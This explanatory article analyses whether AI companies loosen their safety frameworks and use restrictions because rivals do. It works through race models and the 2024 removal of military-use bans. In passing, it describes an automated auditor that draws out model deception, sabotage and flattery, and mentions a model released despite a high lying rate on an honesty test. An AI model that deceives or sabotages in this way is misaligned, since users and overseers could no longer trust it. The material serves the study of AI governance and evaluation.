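# How AI Companies Loosen Safety and Use Restrictions One After Another

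## What counts as rivals loosening their rules one after another?

Companies that build large AI models write many of their own rules about which uses to forbid, which dangers to test for, how long to test before a release, and what the model should refuse to produce. Since 2024, several of the largest have dropped or weakened some of these rules, sometimes within weeks of one another. Critics often call this a race to the bottom, meaning that each firm lowers a standard because others have, and all end up with a lower standard than they would have chosen together. The term applies only if the companies loosened their rules because their rivals did. They could also have been responding to the same customer or fixing rules that worked badly.

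Five American companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) makes Meta AI, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes Grok.

### Four kinds of limit

A use restriction is a rule in a company's public policy or a contract that prohibits certain uses of its models. Public restrictions usually appear in an acceptable use policy, which legally binds customers because it is part of the terms of service or the model's licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) covers 30 developers' policies from April 2024 and identifies 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy named 69 of them and OpenAI's named 46. Only seven of the 30 policies explicitly mentioned weapons. Developers can throttle or ban accounts that break the policy, but Klyman found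 that they rarely disclose how they enforce it.

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Typically, the developer sets a threshold (say, that the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon), promises to test whether a model has crossed it, and states the response, which may be tighter security, safeguards on the released product, or a halt. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR (2025), a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities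 in AI models. Nine of the twelve gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

The promises are often weak to begin with. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework reached 34% and the median was 18%, partly because companies wrote phrases like "may consider" instead of commitments, which lets them relax their practices without changing the text.

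Testing before release is the hardest limit to judge from documents. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, the first of which was to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. A promise to test may not include a length of time, so a company can shorten the testing window (the time testers have with a model before its release) without changing the promise. A lack of published evidence also doesn't prove that a company skipped testing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence alone and warned that some may comply without publishing any.

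Content limits cover what the model will produce, such as sexual material or images of real people. They overlap with use restrictions, but companies also build them into the model through training and filters, so a loosening may first appear in the chatbot's behavior. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), which compared the written terms of five companies, found specific terms on sexually explicit content at Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It also found that the policies of xAI, Google and DeepSeek were much shorter and broader than the others.

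### What a loosening is

A loosening is a change that lets a company do, sell or release something its earlier rule forbade or delayed. Several other things look like loosening but don't meet this definition.

Rewording that leaves a commitment's substance unchanged is the easiest kind of change to exclude. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of safety frameworks and counted a change as material only if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a bad result. Changing "will" to "may" is material by this test, but renumbering the thresholds is not. Some changes that weaken a commitment in Zhu's sense still don't loosen a restriction. For example, Microsoft went from discussing its framework every six months to every twelve, which weakens a promise but doesn't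 let Microsoft release anything it couldn't release before.

An exception for one customer leaves the public rule in force for everyone else. It becomes a loosening once the company offers the same terms to other buyers of that kind, or rewrites the public rule to fit. This distinction is rough, because a single exception for a very large customer, such as a defence ministry, may allow most of what a ban on military use was meant to prevent. Outsiders also have trouble seeing such exceptions. Custom contracts with the firms that distribute a developer's models often carry their own restrictions, and Klyman could not establish how far those contracts alter the published policy.

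Sometimes a company replaces a rule because it did not work. Whether the change counts as loosening depends on what the old rule prevented and whether the new one still prevents it. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, some specialists praised the clearer risk categories, as Fortune (2025) reported, while Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular job). Both could be right, since a single revision can improve one provision and drop another, so each provision has to be counted separately. A loosened provision still counts if the company says the old rule was a bad one, though that may explain why the company loosened it.

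Breaking a rule is also different from loosening it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, separates companies that change their rules from those that evade or ignore them. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a certain honesty test. A week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to coding models. xAI had not changed its rule, though rivals may still have learned from the release.

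### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Suppose one company loosens a rule and a second does the same soon after. What would the second have done if the first had kept its rule?

When an AI company loosens a rule after a rival does, the change is matching if the company would have kept its rule had the rival kept its own. If it would have loosened the rule anyway, the explanation may be a common cause, such as a government demand, a new law or some other outside event that pressed on both companies. It may also be shared learning, meaning that both found through use that the rule blocked harmless work or measured the wrong thing. Or it may be independent drift, meaning that each had private reasons, such as new management or a new product, and the dates are close by chance.

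Political scientists have long used similar categories to describe how laws spread. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) distinguish learning, competition and emulation. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities and found evidence for those three and for coercion by state governments. Gilardi (2016) points out that researchers can study the abandonment of rules in the same way as their adoption.

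Learning from a rival can mean finding out whether a restriction was well made or finding out what penalty follows from dropping it. Gilardi (2010) examined cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 countries and found that governments were more likely to copy a cut where an earlier one had proved compatible with winning elections. A company that sees a rival drop a ban and lose no customers has learned about the penalty, but not about whether the ban was well made. If it then drops its own ban, that counts as matching, because it would not have done so had the rival kept its ban.

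Five kinds of evidence help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | Matching | Common cause | Shared learning | Independent drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and gap in time | Follower moves second, after long enough to react | Moves cluster around the outside event, in any order | Moves come as each firm gains experience | No pattern |
| Was the earlier move public? | Follower must have known of it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant, if each firm found the fault itself | Irrelevant |
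| Stated reasons | Rivals | The demand or the law | Particular faults in the rule | The firm's own plans |
| Who moves first? | Firms most exposed to the rival | Firms most exposed to the outside event | Firms that have used the rule most | No pattern |
| Firms under the same pressure but without such a rival | Keep the rule | Loosen too | Loosen only if they meet the same fault | No pattern |

Stated reasons are the easiest of these to obtain and probably the least reliable. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* pointed out that the announcement didn't mention the Pentagon, which was demanding that same week that Anthropic lift its restrictions on military use. The demand concerned a different set of rules, so the omission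 may be innocent, but nobody could have judged that from the announcement alone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the exposure test some experimental support. Participants adjusted their choices to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Companies may behave differently from players in a game, but if matching drives a sequence, the firms losing ground to the first mover are probably the most likely to follow.

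### The tests on an invented case

Three hypothetical chatbot companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all ban customers from using their models to screen job applicants. Alder publicly drops the ban on 1 March, Birch on 15 March and Cedar in September, so the changes look like a cascade.

Suppose a large staffing company told all its suppliers in February that it would stop using any chatbot that could not screen applicants. Birch sells to that company, and Birch's lawyers had begun redrafting the rule before Alder's announcement. Elm, which works only in Korean and has no competitor in that language to copy, also sells to the staffing company and drops its ban in March. Birch's move therefore looks like the effect of a common cause, the staffing company's demand, and the two-week gap after Alder's announcement is little evidence that Birch copied Alder.

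Cedar never sold to the staffing company, but over the summer it lost two big recruiting clients to Alder, and in its September notice it complained that customers could get screening elsewhere. Dogwood, a fourth company with almost no recruiting business, kept its ban all year. Cedar loosened its ban under competitive pressure that Dogwood didn't face, which is decent evidence of matching.

So the cascade of three contains one case of matching. Cedar's change would not have counted as matching if Alder had lifted its ban only in confidential contracts and Cedar's departing clients had not said why they left, because Cedar would not have known about Alder's change.

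Real cases are harder, mainly because they rarely include a firm like Elm, which feels the same pressure but has no rival. The leading AI companies nearly all compete with each other. Shipan and Volden could compare decisions by 675 cities over 25 years. With only five companies and a few dozen changes, we can use the tests to judge each case but not to make a statistical estimate.

### Why the dates mislead

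Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observational data generally cannot distinguish imitation from prior similarity without strong assumptions, because people who resemble each other tend both to be connected and to behave alike. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people often share an environment that affects all of them. Both problems apply to AI companies, which build similar products and court the same customers and governments.

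A shared deadline can make companies act in quick succession, which can look like imitation. Between 3 and 17 February 2025, eight companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, published or revised a safety framework, according to Zhu's list of documents. The deadline that companies had accepted at Seoul fell in that month, which is enough to explain the cluster.

Early in 2026, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude because Anthropic would not permit certain military uses. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* presented this as a result of competition. It may have been, but the Defense Department was the customer in both cases, so a common cause is just as plausible.

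The dates are also incomplete, because companies make many changes without saying so. Zhu compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Companies failed to identify 64% of the changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one, which gives credit for naming the general class of rule that changed. On the strict reading, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, but the difference nearly vanishes on the lenient reading. Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to just under half if the 173 newly added commitments are included. The coding deserves some caution because Zhu was the only human coder, and Claude models, made by one of the companies studied, did the first pass and the reliability checks.

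Some changes come without a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file of its framework under the same label, and the new text no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones available. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that Anthropic took down several of its 2023 White House commitments, apparently without notice, and that the public learned of it from a watchdog group, the Midas Project. The deletion does not prove that the company's conduct changed. Silent edits lower the count of known changes, and they can also make a follower look like the leader if observers date each change by the day somebody noticed it.

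Attention also falls more heavily on companies that write detailed rules and publish their changes. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of the eight revisions of its policy that Zhu lists, while xAI published no account of any of its four, so anyone looking for loosenings will find Anthropic's first. When the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded nine developers in 2026, xAI was among the four that did not answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. A company with 69 written prohibitions also has far more to loosen than one with a dozen, and a company that never made a rule will not appear on the list.

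This matters for the main question, which is whether looser practices spread between rivals more readily than stricter ones. Counting loosenings alone cannot answer it. The answer requires applying the same tests to both looser and stricter practices, including those that no rival adopted.

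## Why might one company's loosening lead the next to follow?

One company's loosening can lead another to follow only if it changes what the second company loses by keeping its rule or expects to lose by dropping it. The most direct route is through customers. A company that bans a use turns away people who want it, but it loses little business while every competitor has the same ban, because those people have nowhere else to go. Once a competitor lifts its ban, they can go there. The following invented example shows how far loosening can spread through a group of companies and how small a change can stop it.

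### Three firms and one restriction

Three hypothetical companies, Arden, Bell and Cole, sell similar chatbots with the same use restriction. Keeping it is worth $3 million a year to Arden, $12 million to Bell and $19 million to Cole, perhaps because of their founders' convictions, their staff or their reputations. Keeping it also costs each company $(5 + 10k) million a year, where k is the number of its rivals that have dropped theirs. The $5 million comes from outside pressure that every company faces from the start, such as a big customer that pays less to any supplier with the restriction. The 10k is the business lost to rivals without it. A company keeps the restriction as long as it is worth more than it costs.

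| Rivals that have dropped the restriction (k) | Loss from keeping it | Firm that now drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Arden (value 3) |
| 1 | 15 | Bell (value 12) |
| 2 | 25 | Cole (value 19) |

Arden drops the restriction at once because it values the restriction at 3 and would lose 5 by keeping it. Bell and Cole would both have kept theirs at a loss of 5, but with one rival now unrestricted, each would lose 15. That is more than the restriction is worth to Bell, so Bell drops it too. Cole's loss then rises to 25, and Cole drops the restriction even though it valued it at almost four times the original loss.

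Bell and Cole are both matching, but Bell would not have moved without the outside push, because Arden's move alone would have cost it only 10, which is less than 12. So matching and a common cause can both be necessary for the same decision. If the push had been 20 instead of 5, all three firms would have dropped the restriction whatever the others did, and an outsider who saw only the three announcements could not tell that case from the cascade.

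If Bell's value is 18 instead of 12, Arden still drops the restriction and the loss still rises to 15, but Bell and Cole both keep theirs. One firm loosens instead of three because Bell values the rule somewhat more, even though Arden and Cole are unchanged.

With the original values, if all three firms drop the restriction and the big customer then stops caring, the outside push of 5 disappears. A firm that restores the restriction alone still loses 20, because both its rivals operate without it. That loss exceeds even Cole's value of 19, so no firm restores the restriction alone, although none would have dropped it without the push. Bell and Cole could restore it together, since each would then have only one rival without it and would lose 10. Arden would follow because its loss would be zero. Reversing the sequence therefore takes a joint decision, even though Arden could start it alone.

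This sequence depends on the loss rising as rivals drop the restriction. The loss might instead fall to 5 − 2k, because a company that keeps the restriction wins customers who dislike its rivals' decision to drop it. In that case, Arden still drops the restriction, but the loss for Bell and Cole then falls to 3, and both keep it. Arden doesn't restore the restriction, because both its rivals still have it and Arden's own loss is still 5.

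### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) develops this kind of reasoning for crowds. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, only the first person riots. Arden, Bell and Cole have thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, and raising Bell's value to 18 likewise changes its threshold from 1 to 2.

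If F(x) is the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter warned that two almost identical crowds could be reported very differently, with newspapers describing one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. Similarly, three AI companies dropping a rule doesn't show that all three were weakly committed to it, and a rule that survives one company's defection may have survived only narrowly.

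The model leaves out things that matter for companies. It takes people's preferences as given, and in its simple form nobody who has joined ever leaves, so it can't predict whether firms will later restore their restrictions. It also assumes that people react only to what others have already done. With three firms instead of a hundred strangers, Bell can foresee Arden's move and loosen first, which would make Bell look like the leader.

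### Races to be first

Granovetter's model doesn't explain why a company that keeps its restrictions would lose more as rivals loosen theirs. In formal models of AI competition, the reason is usually the advantage of arriving first. These models therefore fit testing windows and promises to pause better than bans on particular uses.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

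If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, their chance of disaster rises to two in three, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team takes slightly fewer precautions in response to the others until nobody gains by cutting further. That could apply to a testing window, which a company can shorten by a few days at a time, but it fits a published ban less well, since a company either has the ban or doesn't.

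Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies' existing incentives to develop AI responsibly may be too weak, and that competition can then create a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer all of them to be careful but each would lose too much by being careful alone. Bell and Cole face this problem once the outside push is gone. The paper leaves open how much the problem depends on who is developing AI, how many developers there are and what they are building.

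In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that each have a technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its technology now, or test it privately for one period and release it later. Release reveals for certain whether the technology is safe, while testing may miss a fault. An unsafe technology does harm before the firm withdraws it, and the firm pays for only part of that harm. If one firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other enters. Because companies build their models in similar ways, if one firm's technology is safe, the other's is more likely to be safe too.

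A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that both technologies are unsafe, and that testing always reveals whether they are. The whole market is worth 1 per period if the product is safe and costs 5 if it isn't. If both firms wait, each expects 0.4, which is an 80% chance of half the market in the second period. If only one releases early and keeps 80% of the market afterwards, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and earn 0.64 in the second, for a total of 0.44. The firm that waits expects 0.16, but would expect 0.3 if it released early too. So both release early, and each expects 0.3 instead of 0.4.

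With these numbers, each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do, so neither is reacting to the other. If the first mover's share is 70% instead of 80%, each firm does best by doing what the other does. When the rival waits, releasing early brings 0.36 and waiting brings 0.4. When the rival releases early, waiting brings 0.24 and releasing too brings 0.3. Both firms can therefore wait until one suspects that the other is about to release. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and in this version one firm's haste does cause the other's.

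Competition can also make firms wait too long. When private tests are poor and the two technologies are very similar, a rival's release is an excellent free test, so each firm may wait for the other to go first, even if the two would earn more together if they didn't wait. For a given first-mover advantage, as the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, and then to a point where neither would release early even if they decided together.

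In models of development speed, one firm's restraint can also depend on its rival's. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm passes the threshold. When the risk is intermediate, racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster relative to their profits want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give way.

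### What one developer's restraint achieves

In these results, much depends on how rivals respond when one firm slows down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each split limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also raises the risk depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, a firm that has more resources may put more into safety as well as speed.

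Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a firm suffers from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that in a race to AGI with large geopolitical stakes, a catastrophe that would hit everyone does not affect each racer's choice between racing and waiting. This explanation is incomplete for a company whose own haste makes the catastrophe more likely, because that company still has some reason to slow down, though the reason may be too weak to change its decision.

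Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues nevertheless find that if one company can convincingly promise to move more slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. Presumably, a company that visibly abandons such a promise gives its competitors a reason to speed up, and weaker safety frameworks could spread from one company to the next this way.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint might achieve, and the results are discouraging. In the paper's model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a takeoff period, which runs from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three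 have at stake. But a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept the delay. (The total hazard is the danger added up over the period, and a reduction of 1% means a fall of 0.01.) Under a common rule that binds all three labs, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25%, the monthly discount rate r. A lab on its own requires Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The Nr term comes to 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5%. A racing lab therefore requires a reduction of 8.25%, about 30 times the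 reduction that would make the delay worthwhile under a common rule.

In the main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% probability. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model can therefore show what a common rule would do if labs raced this hard, and what could explain such speed, but not whether they do race this hard. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if each lab has already been made to count all the hazard it adds. The average of the two is 65%. It falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, in which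 case the contest explains less than half of the gap.

If one of the three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, the level the common rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the lab makes only a small cut, rivals in the baseline case hardly respond, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves labs free to choose their speed.

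The weak response also counts against a cascade, because rivals that barely react when one lab slows down slightly should also barely react when it speeds up slightly. In this model the prize moves every lab regardless of what the others do, much like the outside push of 5 in the three-firm example, though the prize is a far larger push. Standards can therefore fall across a whole group without any company copying another. The models of Choi and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow for more matching, but neither establishes how large the effect is among real companies.

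### The case that competition raises standards

Safety can help a company sell its model, though most of this theory treats it as something that slows the company down and that customers don't pay for. A model that invents legal citations or deletes a customer's database is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, and the customer bears much of the damage. A business that has suffered this will pay more for a model that avoids such failures, and will ask about testing before it signs. A developer that cuts its testing short then loses sales to one that doesn't, as in the version of the three-firm example where the loss falls with each defection.

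Competition could also raise standards. If buyers prefer the more careful product from the start, keeping a safeguard brings in money, and the initial 5 in the example becomes negative. Even a company that puts no value on the safeguard would then keep it. Companies without it would have to catch up, creating a race to the top without anyone having to agree on a common rule.

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which help make models behave as their developers intend. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that runs a model through long, realistic scenarios designed to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and misuse. A separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called this "an alignment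 metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that researchers can improve step by step. Over 2025, the misalignment scores fell sharply at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while their models became more capable.

Rinehart also distrusts holding back because he follows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that nobody knows in advance exactly what will make a technology safe. People find out by building, probing and correcting it, and each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, a company that stops because the next step might be dangerous gives up the knowledge it would need to manage the danger.

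This argument is serious, and I think a theory of competition should account for it, but the evidence for it is thin so far. xAI competes with the other companies but didn't follow the trend, so competition evidently isn't enough by itself to produce it. A score that developers work to improve may improve faster than the behavior it is supposed to measure. The falling scores also don't show whether the companies built these tools because of release pressure or because their researchers were worried. Rinehart himself is not certain that the auditing will keep pace with much more capable models.

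Buyers' demand for safety is uncertain too. CNAS (2026), an American think tank on security policy, suggests that different commercial strategies may lead end users to demand either more or less of it. Buyers also have to be able to judge how safe a model is. A company soon notices if a model gets its invoices wrong, but it has no way to notice that the model is slightly more likely than a competitor's to help a stranger make a pathogen, and the harm from that would mostly fall on others.

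### Who bears the harm

Much of the disagreement depends on who gets hurt. The market argument is strong when it is the customer, as with wrong answers, leaked business data or an agent that damages the customer's systems. Companies should compete to prevent such failures, and a developer that relaxes its tests for them risks losing business. The pressure to be first can still outweigh that risk for a while, particularly if the faults take months to appear and customers find it hard to switch.

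The argument is much weaker where the harm falls on people who are not customers, as when a customer wants help with a cyberattack or a sexual image of a classmate. The victims' losses don't cost the developer money unless a court, an advertiser or some other third party intervenes. Mortgage lenders before 2008 could similarly pass losses on to others by selling their loans. The racing models add little here because being first to offer a particular kind of image brings no large prize. The simpler mechanism in the three-firm example, where subscribers leave for a more permissive chatbot, fits better.

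Liability could make a company take some of this harm into account. In the single-firm version of the model by Choi and colleagues, the firm releases when society would want it to if its liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm from an unsafe product and C is the benefit to consumers for every 1 of profit. If the harm would be 100 and consumers gain as much as the firm, the right liability is 50. If liability is lower, the firm takes too much risk. Even when liability is right for one firm, competition can make two firms release too early. No company could pay anything close to the required sum for a catastrophe that killed millions, which is one reason why, of all the limits companies set, markets are least likely to protect promises to pause.

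Both arguments apply to military use. A defense ministry wants reliable models, so competition for its contracts may well make them more reliable. It may also want fewer restrictions on how it uses them, and the people it watches or targets have no say in the purchase. Better alignment can therefore help a company win a contract that it could lose by keeping a use restriction. Falling misalignment scores don't protect the people being watched or targeted, because a model that does exactly what its operator wants can still be used against them.

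A single large buyer can also concentrate the loss in the first defection. In the example, each defection adds another 10 to the holdout's loss, but a ministry that needs only one willing supplier can take most of its business away from the holdout as soon as the first rival agrees to its terms. The second rival's agreement then adds little to that loss. The ministry's demand and the rival's acceptance also strengthen each other, since a buyer with no alternative supplier can threaten very little.

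## How did the bans on military and weapons use fall in 2024 and 2025?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI prohibited all military use of its models, and Meta did the same for Llama, its family of downloadable models. Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons was also still in place. Anthropic's policy of June 2024 was narrower. It prohibited uses such as designing weapons but didn't exclude armed forces as customers. xAI seems never to have had a ban. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* points out that Amazon and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing to the US government, had never made a promise like Google's. The Pentagon could therefore always buy AI from some company, and the bans mostly limited which ones it could choose.

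### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Google made its promise under pressure from staff who objected to its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018 to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reported more than 4,000 signatures. Google reportedly agreed not to renew the contract.

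On 7 June 2018 Google published AI principles that listed four "applications we will not pursue". These were weapons, technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. The weapons clause covered anything whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help someone else to do so. The clause on overall harm was weaker, because Google could go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The pledge still allowed military customers, and Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

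The protest led Google to leave Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government contracts, became the main supplier of its software. When only one capable supplier keeps a restriction, the customer can usually buy from another.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day, it published a version that dropped the phrase "military and warfare" and told users not to harm themselves or others, giving "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed that week in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 update only as an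 effort to be clearer and give more guidance on particular services.

The new wording was stricter in one respect, since it covered using weapons as well as developing them. But the old rule had also excluded the many military tasks that don't directly involve weapons, such as writing code, processing orders and summarizing reports.

OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping its ban on "military" use. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict published a fuller version of the statement, in which OpenAI said it was unclear whether the old ban would have allowed this work.

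Companies give this kind of reason when experience has shown that a rule blocks something harmless. It is plausible as far as it goes, because it is hard to object to tools that protect open-source software. But OpenAI could have made an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban, instead of deleting it and permitting much more than the DARPA project required.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much military activity is lawful. She also warned that models prone to bias and invented facts would cause more civilian casualties if armies relied on them. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought the new wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as nobody used its models to develop weapons, narrowly defined. She considered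 it disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from its command and control systems.

It is unclear how much the old ban prevented. In 2023, OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some American military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork.

### Anthropic writes exceptions for governments

Anthropic instead loosened its rules by reserving the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, allowed the company to tailor restrictions to a customer's public mission and legal powers if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), a notice published on 10 May, covered elections, high-risk uses, products for children and privacy, but did not mention this clause.

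Anthropic explained the exceptions on 26 June in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or human trafficking, or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic argued that such warnings would give diplomats time to prevent a conflict. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons. The June policy's clause on tracking people without their consent also prohibited "battlefield management applications".

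Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists criteria for choosing agencies, including the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic alone decides whether an agency meets them, and outsiders don't normally see the contracts. Intelligence analysis also isn't cleanly separate from fighting, since a warning that troops are gathering at a particular place can help both a diplomat and someone choosing a target.

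The change still counts as a loosening because Anthropic wrote it for a whole class of customers rather than a single agency. But *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* overstates the change by grouping Anthropic with OpenAI and Meta as companies that removed their restrictions on military applications in 2024. Anthropic allowed one kind of intelligence work and kept its weapons ban.

### Meta, Palantir and Anduril

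Three announcements came within a month of each other at the end of 2024. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama had banned military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Meta was making Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. The ban still applied to other users. Meta gave similar access to governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. It extended the arrangement to more allies in September 2025.

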